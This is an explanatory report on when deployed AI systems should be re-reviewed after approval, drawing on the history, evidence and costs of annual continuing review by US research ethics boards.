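# When deployed AI systems should be re-reviewed after initial approval

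## Approval, re-review and the four triggers

Re-review of a deployed AI system is a fresh decision on whether it may stay in use, and on what conditions. It is needed because reviewers approve a system based on what they know at the time, and the software, its users and its circumstances all change afterwards. Few institutions have much practice at re-reviewing AI, but research ethics committees have re-reviewed studies for decades. In the United States, these committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), must approve most studies on human subjects before they begin, and for a long time they also had to re-review approved studies at least once a year.

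### What an approval covers

An AI system can pass through several approvals before it reaches users. A developer decides to release it. A regulator may have to allow it onto the market. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves software that counts as a medical device. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that a manufacturer can also agree a plan of future updates with the agency, and that the updates in that plan then need no new application. Finally, a hospital or public agency decides whether to adopt the system. This decision is narrower because it concerns the organization's own patients or claimants, staff and computers.

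The European Union's AI Act requires a "conformity assessment" for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines this as the process of demonstrating whether a system meets the Act's requirements. Under the 2024 text on the Commission's *Article 43* page, providers (the companies that put systems on the market under their own name) assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas on the Act's list of high-risk uses. An outside assessor may be involved only in the eighth, biometrics. These assessments have no track record yet, because under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) the high-risk requirements start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU product law already covers.

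*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for making deployment decisions. The method has not yet been tested in practice. Under it, approval applies to a configured system: a model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data, safeguards and surroundings. According to the paper, a sound decision comes from a named authority, holds for a limited period and carries conditions, and the evidence behind it supports only the configuration that was tested.

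Suppose a hospital approves a tool that summarizes patient records for its emergency doctors. A committee tests it in March on adults' records, with the tool running on one particular model. By October, the vendor has moved the tool to a newer model, the hospital has redesigned the form nurses use to record allergies, and doctors who checked every summary against the record in spring now check perhaps one in ten. Nobody has broken a rule, but the committee approved a different tool for what was, in practice, a different emergency department.

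*Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes one part of this problem. People who work with an AI system learn over time when to trust it. An update can change the system's behaviour so that what they learned applies only to the old version, and the AI Act permits many such updates without a new assessment. Freezing the software would not solve the problem, because a system that never changes becomes less suited to its conditions as they change. The argument is conceptual and gives no figure for how often users misjudge an updated system in this way, but it shows why compliance with the rules cannot guarantee that an old approval still holds.

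Many approvals have no stated end date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI governance with aviation certification, describes the default for AI governance documents as "implicit permanent validity". It recommends that each document state a date after which someone must check it again, the events that require an earlier check, and the person responsible for starting one.

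### Re-review, monitoring and incident response

Monitoring means collecting data on a system in use, such as a dashboard showing that the share of summaries with an error has risen from 2% to 5%. This can prompt a re-review, in which people with the power to withdraw the tool decide whether 5% is acceptable. A hospital could therefore monitor a tool well for years and never re-review it. Srivastava builds this separation into a register of evidence. When a change undermines a test result, the register flags that a decision is due, and a named authority has to make it.

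Incident response also differs from re-review. It aims to limit immediate harm by switching a system off, restoring an earlier version or warning users. The hospital's technicians might restore last month's model within an hour of a bad summary, and their work would then be done. The re-review would still have to decide whether the hospital should keep using a tool whose vendor can replace the model overnight.

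Srivastava lists five possible outcomes of a re-review: let the system keep running within its limits, restrict it, pass the decision to a higher authority, have someone fix and retest it, or stop it. Letting the system keep running requires a new authorization with its own record, so a committee cannot renew an approval by doing nothing.

### Four triggers and two kinds of error

A trigger is the event or measurement that makes a re-review due. There are four kinds, and the hospital's tool can illustrate them all.

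A calendar trigger is a set date for re-review. The committee approves the tool for twelve months and meets again when that period ends, whether or not anything has happened.

A change trigger occurs when the system or its capabilities change, such as when the vendor moves to a newer model or a new connection lets the tool order blood tests as well as summarize them.

An incident trigger is a harm or a near miss. In a near miss, for example, a summary leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy, but a pharmacist notices before anyone gives the drug.

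A usage trigger is a change in who uses the system or what they use it for. For example, the children's ward starts using a tool that the committee tested only on adults. The software has not changed, but the ward is using it outside its intended purpose, which is the use the hospital assessed and approved.

Any of the four triggers can go wrong by prompting a review that finds nothing (an empty review) or by failing to prompt one that was necessary (a missed review).

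| Trigger | An empty review | A missed review |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Twelve months pass and nothing relevant has changed | The vendor replaces the model in month two, and the committee next meets in month twelve |
| Change | The vendor corrects a spelling mistake in a menu | Forty small patches, each too minor to count, add up to a different tool |
| Incident | A doctor reports an omission, but the fact was never in the patient's record | Poor summaries delay treatment, and nobody connects the delays with the tool |
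| Usage | A second emergency department with similar patients adopts the tool | Billing staff start using summaries to settle insurance claims, and the committee never hears of it |

Srivastava's scheme grades changes one at a time, and he acknowledges that it can miss the combined effect of many changes, such as the forty patches. He leaves each organization to set a limit on how much change may accumulate.

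Reducing one of these errors increases the other. A hospital that reviews its tool after every patch will miss few important changes but hold many reviews that find nothing; one that waits for a major new version will do the reverse. Empty reviews take up staff time, while patients bear most of the harm from missed changes. Nobody can tell in advance which reviews will be empty, so a low rate of findings does not by itself show that a trigger is useless. Whether the trigger is worth keeping depends on how serious the rare finding is and how much work each review takes.

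### How institutional review boards work

The rules for IRBs come from the Common Rule, the US federal policy on human-subjects research, which appears in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR) as *Protection of Human Subjects*. The policy covers research that federal agencies conduct, support or regulate. A board has at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Before it approves a study, it must find, among other things, that the researchers have minimized the risks to subjects, the remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits, subjects are selected fairly, and subjects will give informed consent unless the rules allow a waiver.

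How much scrutiny a study gets depends heavily on whether it involves more than minimal risk. Minimal risk means that the harm or discomfort to expect from the study is no likelier and no greater than what people meet in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. There are three levels of review:

- **Exempt** studies fall into listed low-risk categories, such as many anonymous surveys, and escape most of the policy's requirements. Some still need a limited check of how the researchers will protect privacy.
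- **Expedited** review is for studies that appear on a federal list and involve no more than minimal risk. The board's chair or an experienced member can approve such a study alone but cannot reject it.
- **Full board** review covers the rest. A majority of the members must attend the meeting, at least one non-scientist among them, and a majority of those present must vote in favour.

The boundaries between the levels are not always clear. Walch-Patterson (2020) notes in *Exemptions and Limited Institutional Review Board Review* that surveys, interviews and reviews of medical records can be low-risk enough for exemption, but that minimal-risk research sometimes goes to a full board, partly because reviewers have found the rules vague.

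After approval, a study can return to the board by three routes. The scheduled route is continuing review, which takes place at least once a year for studies that need the full board, and more often if the risk warrants it. Since the 2017 revision of the Common Rule, studies eligible for expedited review no longer need continuing review unless the board decides otherwise. The board applies the same criteria as it did the first time, but *Continuing Review Guidance (2010)*, from the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), advises it to presume that the study still meets them and to look for new information that would change that view.

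If a study's approval expires before the board renews it, the gap is called a lapse, and all work with human subjects has to stop until re-approval, with narrow exceptions. In a worked example from the office's parent department, HHS (Health and Human Services), a study's one-year approval expires on October 1, 2010, but the investigator doesn't submit the progress report until October 31. The work has to stop from October 1 until the board re-approves the study in mid-November.

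An amendment is a change to an approved study. The investigator must get the board's approval before making it, unless the change is necessary to remove an apparent immediate hazard to subjects. In that case, which amounts to incident response, the investigator makes the change first and the board considers it afterwards.

The third route is a report of an unanticipated problem, which the institution must promptly send to the board. The Common Rule does not define the term, but 2007 guidance from HHS sets three tests: the event was unexpected, it was at least possibly related to the research, and it suggests a greater risk of harm than anyone had recognized. A near miss can qualify because the tests do not require actual harm. The AI Act's "serious incident", as the European Commission page defines it, is narrower in this respect because it requires an actual consequence, such as a death,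 serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations.

These routes correspond to three of the four triggers, with continuing review tied to the calendar, amendments to changes, and problem reports to incidents. Each is required separately. OHRP holds that reviewing a study's amendments and problem reports during the year does not count as continuing review, because only continuing review reassesses the project as a whole. Conversely, the University of Pittsburgh reminds its researchers that they must still submit amendments and reportable events for studies that do not require continuing review.

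A shift in use has no separate route to re-review. A study hardly needs one, because the protocol (the approved plan) fixes who takes part and what happens to them. An investigator who wants to recruit children into a study of adults must propose an amendment. Recruiting them without doing so breaks the rules, and the institution must report the breach if it is serious or continuing. Boards also find some drift at continuing review, where OHRP suggests that they compare the number of subjects enrolled with the number planned. All of these checks depend on a written plan to compare the study with.

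### Where a study and a deployed system differ

A deployed AI system often has no such plan. The provider of a narrow medical tool may describe its purpose in some detail, but no document lists what millions of people will ask of a general-purpose chatbot. Users can also change how they use a system without proposing the change to anyone.

Responsibility for a deployed AI system is also more divided than responsibility for a study. A study has a named investigator who runs it, knows when it is about to change and has to ask permission first. The amendment process works because the person making the change also answers to the board. In the hospital example, the vendor changes the model, the hospital holds the approval and the doctors decide how far to rely on the result. When the vendor makes a silent update, one that materially affects the system's behaviour without public disclosure, the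 hospital has nothing to submit to its committee.

Studies and AI systems also differ in how long they last. HHS guidance lets the board close a study's file once the investigators have finished collecting and analysing identifiable data. The Common Rule drops the yearly review even earlier, when only data analysis or follow-up through ordinary clinical care remains, so oversight shrinks as contact with subjects does. An AI system stays in service until somebody withdraws it, and its exposure may well grow as more people adopt it. New versions can also appear within weeks of each other, so a yearly review could miss several of them.

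The reviewers also differ. An IRB member with a conflicting interest may not take part in a review, whereas the AI Act leaves many providers to assess themselves. An IRB's task is also deliberately narrow. Under the eCFR text, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they weigh. For an AI system with millions of users, such long-range effects may be the main reason for re-review.

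These differences weaken some parts of the comparison more than others. A finding that yearly review turns up little in stable, low-risk studies would be weak evidence about a tool whose model has changed three times since spring. But if yearly reviewers miss problems even when they have a protocol to check against and an investigator to question, reviewers of AI systems, who often have neither, should expect to miss at least as many.

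## What annual ethics review of approved research finds and misses

At its yearly review of a study, an IRB has a written protocol to compare the study with and a named investigator to question. Since the 1990s, federal inspectors, auditors and a few researchers have looked at how boards use these advantages. Most of them found that the reviews were quick paperwork checks that seldom changed anything. It is harder to know why, because the lack of changes could mean that the studies were going well or that the files left out problems.

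### From progress report to new expiry date

Suppose a board approves a trial of a heart drug on 10 March, for 60 patients at one fixed dose. Early the next year, the investigator submits a progress report. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) lists what the board should review, including the number of subjects enrolled, any withdrawals and adverse events, new information relevant to the study, the amendments so far and the current consent form.

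Not every board member reads all this. At one meeting the inspectors attended, the board relied on its administrative staff and on a "primary reviewer", a member who had read the papers beforehand. The reviewer mainly judges whether the benefits still justify the risks, given the year's results. Suppose 41 patients have joined the heart trial, three have left because of dizziness, and a trial abroad has reported the same side effect. The reviewer might recommend renewing approval once the consent form mentions dizziness.

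The members then vote at a meeting, unless the study qualifies for expedited review. If they are not satisfied, they can defer the study to a later meeting. If they renew the approval, it lasts at most another year.

If approval isn't renewed by its expiry date, it lapses and the research has to stop. *Lapse in Institutional Review Board Continuing Review Approval* (Tsan and Nguyen, 2015) explains that there is no grace period, even when the board caused the delay. Patients already in the trial may continue only if the board decides this is in their best interests, for instance because stopping the drug would put them at greater risk.

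### What inspectors saw in the 1990s

For the 1998 report, the inspectors spoke with representatives of about 75 IRBs, visited six academic health centres, sat in on board meetings and went along on FDA inspections. Their evidence is what they saw and what people told them, since they did not audit any board or investigate any particular study. The six centres were among the most heavily funded in the country, and their boards were probably busier than most.

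Three years earlier, federal officials had written to boards that continuing review must be "substantive and meaningful". Boards responded mainly by following the correct procedure. One board approved several annual renewals in the last 15 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour meeting, which the inspectors described as not at all uncommon. Many members told the inspectors that annual review just repeated the initial review unless a study had an obvious problem. Some regarded it as a job for the staff and spent little or no time on the reports before the meeting.

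The workload makes this easy to understand. At the centres the inspectors visited, a typical meeting of about two and a half hours covered 18 initial reviews, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 adverse-event reports. That is 91 items, not counting annual renewals, or about 100 seconds each if the members had divided their time evenly. New submissions had risen by an average of 42% in five years. In *Scientific Research* (1996), Congress's audit agency, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), had already warned about the pace of meetings. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, GAO noted that boards might spend only one or two minutes on a study and relied heavily on investigators' assessments of themselves. Tsan and Nguyen's summary is that GAO found boards typically did continuing review superficially or not at all.

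Adverse-event reports, each describing a serious and unexpected harm to a subject, were supposed to alert boards between renewals. One board was receiving about 200 a month, and another had received several boxes of them within a few weeks, because the sponsors of large trials preferred to report too much rather than risk liability. An official at one board reviewed its last two meetings for the inspectors and found that members had considered 32 reports at one and 21 at the other, none of which had led to any change. Other boards described much the same experience.

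Those 53 reports seldom stated how many patients the whole trial had enrolled, so they cannot all be dismissed as false alarms. A board told only of three heart attacks cannot tell whether they occurred among 50 patients or 5,000, which would call for different decisions. The zero therefore reflects the quality of the reports as much as the safety of the trials. When a report did lead to a change, it was usually to the description of risks in the consent form.

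The boards also regularly received amendments. Most were minor and the boards processed them routinely, though occasionally one prompted a serious look at the whole project. The inspectors worried most about changes that investigators never reported, because a board depends on the investigator to notice that a study has changed and to ask for approval.

An IRB could stop a study at its institution, but other bodies often had better information about that study. Many large trials have a data safety monitoring board, an independent panel of scientists and statisticians that analyses the results as they accumulate. The National Cancer Institute also required an audit of every site in its cooperative trials at least once every 36 months, or 700 to 800 site audits a year. Neither the panels nor the audit teams reported their findings to the IRBs. The FDA did not routinely tell IRBs when it acted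 against an investigator, and some IRBs learned of such cases from the press. However, the IRB at one large academic centre had regularly asked sponsors for the safety panels' data, and none had yet refused.

A companion volume, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Institutional Review Boards: A Time for Reform* (1998), records that two associations, one for research ethics professionals and one for medical colleges, found some of the inspection's wording alarmist and broader than the method could support. The advocacy group Public Citizen thought the inspectors should have gone further. The Office changed some terms but kept its conclusion that the system's effectiveness was in jeopardy, while stating that it had not documented widespread harm to subjects. The associations were right to object about harm, because the inspectors had not measured it. Their objection is weaker against the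 account of how boards spent their time, because much of that account came from board members.

Tsan and Nguyen mention stronger federal oversight, more institutional support for boards and better training since then. But in its follow-up report, *Protecting Subjects*, the HHS Office of Inspector General still found that many boards gave continuing review low priority and knew little about what happened during consent and research.

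### Protocol creep and the checks that reveal it

Several board officials told the 1998 inspectors that they worried about "protocol creep", in which a study gradually goes beyond what the board approved. The investigator might enrol more subjects than planned or raise the dose. Each step can seem reasonable to the person taking it. In the heart trial, a doctor might enrol a 61st patient who is keen to join, and then a 62nd, or try a slightly higher dose on patients who are not responding.

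The investigator should propose an amendment before any of these steps. If that does not happen, the board's next chance to find out is the progress report, which the investigator also writes. An investigator who has lost count of the patients will report the wrong number, and one who is hiding the extra patients will report the planned 60. Comparing enrolled with planned numbers, as OHRP suggests, can therefore catch only an excess that the investigator has reported. Reading more carefully would not help much, because the board would be checking one document from the investigator against another.

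To detect creep reliably, a board needs a record kept by someone other than the investigator. The HHS Office of Inspector General used such records in *Investigational Devices* (1995), which examined the trials of four experimental medical devices at the FDA's request. Inspectors checked manufacturers' shipping records to see whether more devices had gone out than the protocols allowed. They also read the boards' files and interviewed manufacturers, investigators and board representatives. The inspectors found weaknesses in the boards' oversight of all four devices and problems with distribution or record-keeping for three, and concluded that boards depended on what investigators told them.

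Looking back on this inquiry in 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General said it had found reason for concern at 11 of the 20 sites it visited. It gave three examples:

- Doctors had implanted a device in three times the number of subjects that the protocol specified.
- Researchers had started a study without making the changes to the consent form that the board had demanded.
- A project had carried on for six weeks after the board suspended it.

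Of the three cases, only the extra implants are protocol creep. In the consent form case, the board had spotted a problem and set a condition, but the study went ahead without meeting it. Suspension is about the strongest decision a board can make, yet work on the suspended project continued anyway. A more thorough annual review might have caught the extra implants if someone had asked for the shipping records. In the other two cases, the board had already made its decision and needed someone to check whether the researchers had obeyed.

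The figure of 11 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often studies go wrong, and the Office acknowledged that four case studies could not establish how widespread the problems were. The inspectors chose the four devices from a database of 1,509 applications, and the FDA had suggested one of them because it already suspected the manufacturer of selling the device commercially under cover of a trial. They also left out single-site trials because they expected this practice to be more common in larger ones. Devices may also be especially prone to creep, since manufacturers could recover development costs by charging for experimental devices and investigators could charge patients for the procedures, so each extra subject brought in money. Drug companies could rarely charge for experimental drugs in this way.

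The 1998 report mentions a few other checks that went beyond the investigator's own account. In one, a presidential advisory committee surveyed 1,882 patients in the waiting rooms of 16 hospitals. It established that 371 of them had been research subjects, but almost 20% of those 371 said they never had been. Some had no doubt forgotten, so the figure does not measure failed consent. Still, a board that sees only the wording of a consent form cannot learn whether patients understood it.

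The FDA also inspected boards. Its drug centre found deficiencies in consent documents at 24% of the boards it inspected in 1995, 28% in 1996 and 41% in 1997. A review of paperwork ought to be good at catching such faults. The increase is hard to interpret because the FDA returned more often to boards with a bad record. One board used a computer-assisted search of published research to look for studies at its own institution, and found researchers who had never submitted their work for review. Scheduled re-review could not have caught them because it covers only research that has already been approved.

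Boards have the authority to observe a study or the consent process, or to send someone else to do so, but they seldom used it. Five of the eleven independent boards the inspectors interviewed had no policy of routine site visits, and when boards did look more closely, it was usually because they had learned of a particular concern.

Lack of time was one reason, but many boards also disliked the idea in principle. "We are not watchdogs," one member told the inspectors. Boards rely on investigators to volunteer information, and many officials feared losing that cooperation if they did anything resembling policing. The bioethicist Robert Levine, whom the report cites, had argued that starting from distrust would take up much of members' time and that few of them had any training for such work. The HHS Office of Inspector General replied that trust was vital but not sufficient. Its device inquiry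 supports that reply, since relying on trust had failed to prevent serious breaches. The inquiry does not show how many visits would be worth the effort, because nobody in these inquiries applied both trust-based review and visits to the same studies and counted what each found.

### How often a board sends a renewal back

*Characteristics and Causes for Non-Accrued Clinical Research* (Tice, Carroll and colleagues, 2013) provides some of the few figures on the outcome of continuing review, although its purpose was to explain why so many approved studies never enrol anyone. It covers all 848 clinical studies that closed at Northwestern University in 2010 and 2011, of which 144 had ended without enrolling a subject. The full board had approved 94 of those 144, and for these the researchers counted how many submissions of each kind the board had deferred.

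| Submission to the full board | Reviewed | Deferred | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| New study | 94 | 23 | 24% |
| Continuing review | 24 | 1 | 4% |
| Amendment | 43 | 3 | 7% |
| Safety report or other | 13 | 0 | 0% |

The large contrast between the first two rows fits the inspectors' picture of boards that concentrate on new studies, but the sample strongly favoured uneventful renewals. It contained only studies with no subjects, which could not have injured anybody, enrolled too many people or misled them about the risks. Most of the problems a continuing review is meant to find could not have occurred. Studies with subjects may well produce more deferrals, but Tice and colleagues did not count deferrals for those.

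The sample is also small. With one deferral in 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to about 20%. Even a careful board should defer a smaller share of renewals than of new proposals, because it has already sent the worst designs back for revision at initial review. A deferral rate therefore cannot distinguish a good board with sound studies from a careless board with bad ones.

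Reviewers could have noticed that these studies had enrolled no subjects. The 144 studies went through 140 continuing reviews, counting both full-board and expedited reviews. They stayed open for almost 21 months on average, and eight lasted more than four years, seven of them without an outside sponsor. A study that lasts four years should come up for renewal at least three times, each time with a progress report showing no subjects. The long durations suggest that boards were asking whether a study was dangerous and paying less attention to whether it still had a purpose. They may still have had good reasons to renew, since nobody was at risk and a study of a rare disease can wait a long time for its first patient.

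### What happens when an approval runs out

It is easier to study whether research stops when approval lapses than how good a review is, because an auditor can check the dates. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the largest integrated health care system in the United States, requires its facilities to audit every active human-subjects study every three years. Tsan and Nguyen, who worked in the office that oversees VA research, analysed the audit results for 2010 to 2013.

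In each of those years, approval had lapsed in 6 to 7% of the studies that needed continuing review. About 60% of facilities had no lapses in a given year, while about 20% had lapse rates above 10%. Ten facilities exceeded 10% in at least three of the four years. Lapse rates did not differ by a statistically significant amount between large and small research programmes, or between facilities that used a university's board and those that used a VA board.

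The rate also did not improve, although the VA sent facilities their results every year. Other lapses that had been about as common fell sharply over the same period. The share of research staff without a current document setting out their permitted duties dropped from 7.65% to 0.65%, and the share with overdue training dropped from 5.86% to 1.64%. One likely reason the renewal rate did not improve is that a timely renewal requires the investigator to send the report early enough and the board to find time for it.

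More encouragingly, fewer than 0.20% of investigators continued their research after approval lapsed, not counting activities that the board had allowed for the good of patients already enrolled. If that is a share of all investigators, not just those whose approval had lapsed, it equals roughly one lapsed study in thirty, which still means nearly everyone stopped. The true figure could be higher, because some who continued may have kept it out of the records that the auditors checked.

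A review deadline does not guarantee that research stops when approval lapses. At the VA, a committee must re-review each animal research project on a schedule. Tsan, Grabenbauer and Nguyen (2016), in *Lapse in Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee Continuing Reviews*, found that researchers had continued work on 25 of 53 lapsed projects (47%) in 2012 and 2 of 27 (7%) in 2015. They suggest that reporting each facility's results back to it, alongside the national average, may have contributed to the improvement in its reviews.

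The VA also tried to reduce lapses at its worst-performing facilities. *Improving Rates of Lapse in IRB Continuing Reviews* covers ten facilities whose lapse rates had been above the national average for three years in a row. All ten drew up remedial plans. Eight improved markedly, and the two that did not improve had not fully carried out their plans. The most useful measures were simple, such as tracking expiry dates, warning investigators at least 60 days ahead and reminding them to submit the paperwork. The study had no comparison group, and facilities picked for bad results tend to improve somewhat anyway, though three bad years in a row make chance a less convincing explanation.

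These findings cover only whether reviews happened on time. A board that spent ten seconds on each study before renewing it would score perfectly on the VA's measure. A lapse also does not mean that a study has become dangerous. The rule stops research regardless of its quality, and it stopped 6 to 7% of studies because of late paperwork.

### Whether anyone has measured protection

Ethics boards exist to protect research subjects, but researchers have hardly tested whether subjects fare better because of them. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015) screened 4,234 titles and abstracts on research ethics review and kept 198 papers. None reported a controlled trial of a review procedure, randomized or otherwise. Almost three quarters (147) assessed administrative processes, only 23 dealt with monitoring after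 approval, and only seven studied research participants. The search covered English-language papers up to March 2014 and may have missed work in social science databases.

Abbott and Grady had already pointed to the same gap in a 2011 systematic review. They concluded, as Nicholls and colleagues report, that data on the risks participants actually experience would help clarify what people should expect of ethics review.

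Only two of the 198 papers followed a committee's work over time. One traced the projects that a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978 and found that 43% had finished, 26% were still running, 20% had been abandoned by the researchers and 3% were suspended. These figures do not show what happened to the people in the projects. Another team that set out to follow approved trials long term had trouble getting ethical approval for its own study because it did not have the trial researchers' consent to look at their applications.

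*The Problem*, a University of Pennsylvania page that makes the case for more research on ethics oversight, notes that the system's burdens are well studied but its benefits are not, partly because it is much harder to show that a board prevented a harm than to record one that occurred. The staff hours spent on review, by contrast, appear in a budget.

GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that neither OHRP nor the FDA had assessed how well IRB reviews protect subjects. Their inspections check whether boards follow the regulations. About 2,300 boards operate in the United States, and OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. The FDA averaged 133 a year between 2010 and 2021.

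GAO recommended that the two agencies bring experts together to find ways of measuring this and adopt them as appropriate. The agencies held several meetings, including a public panel in October 2024 on four possible approaches. HHS did not adopt any new measure, but GAO closed the recommendation as implemented because the discussions had met its intent. One idea on GAO's list was the "mock protocol", an invented study with known faults planted in it. An evaluator could give the same one to several boards and count how many faults each board found. Doing the same with an invented progress report would directly measure how much a paper review misses when the evidence is in the file.

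### What a fixed date may achieve without leaving a trace

Defenders of continuing review can fairly object that counting deferrals and changes misses much of its value. It is the only time a board has to consider the whole study. Over a year, the heart trial's investigator might submit three amendments: to admit older patients, to extend the treatment from three months to six, and to cut the number of blood tests. The board might reasonably approve each one, but together they mean that frailer people take the drug for longer with fewer checks. Annual review is when someone is supposed to consider all three together.

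Medical knowledge can also change while a study stays the same. Suppose half the patients in the heart trial receive a placebo, and another team shows that a new drug saves lives in the same condition. Giving patients a placebo may no longer be acceptable, but the protocol hasn't changed and nobody has been harmed, so nobody has to send the board an amendment or problem report. Some officials told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they doubted whether boards got enough up-to-date information to judge such changes. A fixed review date gives the board an occasion to reconsider the placebo, but whether anyone does so depends on the reviewer, and a board that passes several renewals in 15 minutes is unlikely to raise the question.

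Annual review may also deter abuse. After interviewing officials, researchers and other experts, GAO concluded in 1996 that the visible activity of boards and federal agencies had made researchers more aware of ethical standards and had deterred abuse. It admitted that little data measured this directly, and its conclusion was about oversight as a whole, of which annual review is a small part. GAO also suggested that detecting harm is a sign that oversight is working. That reasoning needs some care, because if finding no harm is also credited to deterrence, no result could count against the review.

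A more specific version of the argument is that the deadline prompts investigators to fix problems before the board looks. In January, the heart trial's investigator counts the patients for the progress report, finds 63 instead of 60, and sends the board an amendment and an explanation. The board renews the approval in March without comment. Anyone counting the problems found by continuing review would record none here, even though the investigator found this one because the deadline was approaching. The VA figures make this plausible because they show that investigators take expiry dates seriously.

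Boards could use records they already keep to test whether deadlines prompt corrections. If they do, amendments and reports of past mistakes should cluster in the weeks before approvals expire. If these are instead spread evenly through the year, this part of the defence is much weaker.

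## What annual review costs and why it was dropped for minimal-risk research

Continuing review seldom changed the studies that boards looked at, and it took up a lot of their agendas, so it was harder to justify than a quick check that found as little. Bell, Whiton and Connelly (1998), in *Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491*, surveyed boards for the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. They estimated that the 491 boards in their study carried out 284,000 reviews in a year, most of them around 1995. About 116,000 of these were renewals, compared with 105,000 reviews of new studies and 63,000 of amendments.

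### What a renewal costs a board

The most detailed cost figures come from boards that review VA research. Wagner, Chadwick and Cruz (2002), in *The cost of operating institutional review boards (IRBs) in the VA*, surveyed the administrators of 109 boards and got usable answers from 71. They added up salaries, office space, supplies and training, then divided the total by the number of actions a board took in a year, counting each new study, renewal, amendment and adverse-event report as one action.

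An action cost an average of $124 at large boards (about 2,700 actions a year), $448 at medium-sized boards, and $2,556 at small boards (about 50 actions a year). A trade article, *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability* (2006), gives the figures that Wagner's group published in a journal in 2004: $187, $416 and $2,781. An action cost about 21 times as much at a small board as at a large one by the first set of figures, and about 15 times as much by the second, because a board needs an administrator and an office even if it reviews few studies.

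These averages do not give the price of a renewal, because a side-effect report filed in a few minutes counts as one action, just like a new drug trial that a committee argues over for an hour. But survey respondents also reported how they divided their time, so the cost of renewals can be roughly separated from the rest. The average board handled 234 renewals and 199 new studies a year. In meetings, chairs put 16% of their effort into renewals and 47% into new studies.

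The average board had 1.7 committees, each meeting 16 times a year for two hours, for a total of about 54 hours a year. If committees divided their time the way chairs divided their effort, a renewal that went to the full board got about 3 minutes and a new study about 13. The same calculation for administrators, who spent about 25 hours a week on this work, gives 40 minutes for a renewal and 82 for a new study.

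Fees followed a similar pattern at Albany Medical College, which at one time charged $2,200 for a review, nothing for the first annual renewal and $500 for later ones, according to Relias Media's *Supply and demand*.

| Measure | New study | Renewal | Renewal as a share of new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting time, full-board reviews only | 13 minutes | 3 minutes | 23% |
| Administrator's time | 82 minutes | 40 minutes | 49% |
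| Fee at Albany Medical College | $2,200 | $500 after a free first renewal | 23% |

The times come from dividing averages by other averages and rely on people's memories of how they spent a year, so they could easily be off by a third. They still suggest that a renewal took between a quarter and half as much effort as a new study. Renewals took up 12% of administrators' time and 15% of chairs' time. Applying those shares to the average board's total spending of $189,000 gives a cost of roughly $100 to $120 per renewal in 2001.

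Even that figure is probably too high for the renewals that the government later abolished. About a quarter of the renewals in Wagner and colleagues' survey (61 of 234) were expedited, so a single member could approve them without a meeting. Minimal-risk studies mostly fall into this cheaper group.

The National Cancer Institute's central board offers another way to compare the two kinds of review. It was meant to review large cancer trials on behalf of many hospitals, so that each hospital's own board had less to do. *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002), which supported this approach, described the existing review of ongoing research as minimal and often perfunctory. In *Central Institutional Review Board (CIRB)*, Mooney, Goldberg and Wagner (2009) reported a survey of 300 research staff and 50 local boards, including some at hospitals that did not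 use the central board.

Using the central board saved $717 per initial review. Research staff spent 6.1 fewer hours on the paperwork and got their approval 34 days sooner. The survey found no significant difference for renewals and amendments. It covered only 50 boards and relied on self-reported hours, so it could have missed a small saving, but the result is consistent with local boards already spending little on renewals.

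The central board cost about $160,000 a month to run in 2008 and saved about $106,000 a month on some 148 initial reviews. Its net cost was therefore about $55,000 a month, not counting any benefit from faster and more predictable approvals.

### What researchers spend, and what nobody counts

The investigator's team has to prepare the progress report, answer questions and file the new approval. In *Regulatory Burden of IRB Submissions*, Enselman, Humfleet and Bashllari timed such tasks at the University of Michigan's cancer centre using a time-tracking system. They compared 41 industry-sponsored trials under the university's own board with 41 under commercial boards. With the university's board, staff spent an average of 72 minutes on each renewal or closure of a study. An application to amend the protocol took 528 minutes, and distributing the board's approval notices took another 336 minutes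 each time.

These were complex cancer trials, and a survey study would need far less work of every kind, but the proportions are still informative. A team that filed one renewal and two protocol amendments in a year would spend 72 minutes on the renewal and more than 17 hours on the amendments. Abolishing the renewal would barely reduce that team's workload, because investigators must still submit amendments.

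Several costs are missing from these studies. Wagner and colleagues left out legal advice and the time of senior officials, and assigned no cost to ordinary members' time because they assumed boards did not pay for it. Almost half the chairs were neither paid by the board nor released from other duties. The cost of unpaid time usually falls on a hospital department, whose doctors review protocols instead of seeing patients.

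A study by the health economist Margaret Byrne did put a price on members' time. According to *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability*, members at busy boards spent about a third less time on each protocol than members at quiet ones. At some institutions staff spent a third as much time on reviewing as members did, and at others 12 times as much. Byrne pointed out that quality can't be judged from cost, since an efficient board doing good reviews could spend the same as an inefficient one doing bad reviews. Renewals at large boards may therefore be cheap because staff are experienced, or because members are too rushed to read the file.

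Review also burdens people outside the board. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* lists the time researchers spend preparing submissions, the effort participants put into reading long consent forms, and the harm to public health when useful research starts late. Wagner and colleagues report that the extra local reviews for an eight-site study of heroin dependence treatment, 70 actions in all, cost $56,191. The boards bore $29,824 of that, the study's coordinating centre $16,951, and the investigators at the eight sites $9,416, so counting only the boards' spending would miss nearly half the total.

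Delay matters less for renewals than for new studies, which cannot begin until the board approves them. An approved study continues during its renewal as long as the old approval has not expired. The serious delays come when approval lapses and the study has to stop, and none of these cost studies estimated what those stoppages cost.

Some of the spending protected no one. Tice and colleagues counted 607 submissions after the initial ones for the 144 Northwestern studies that never enrolled a subject, or about four per study.

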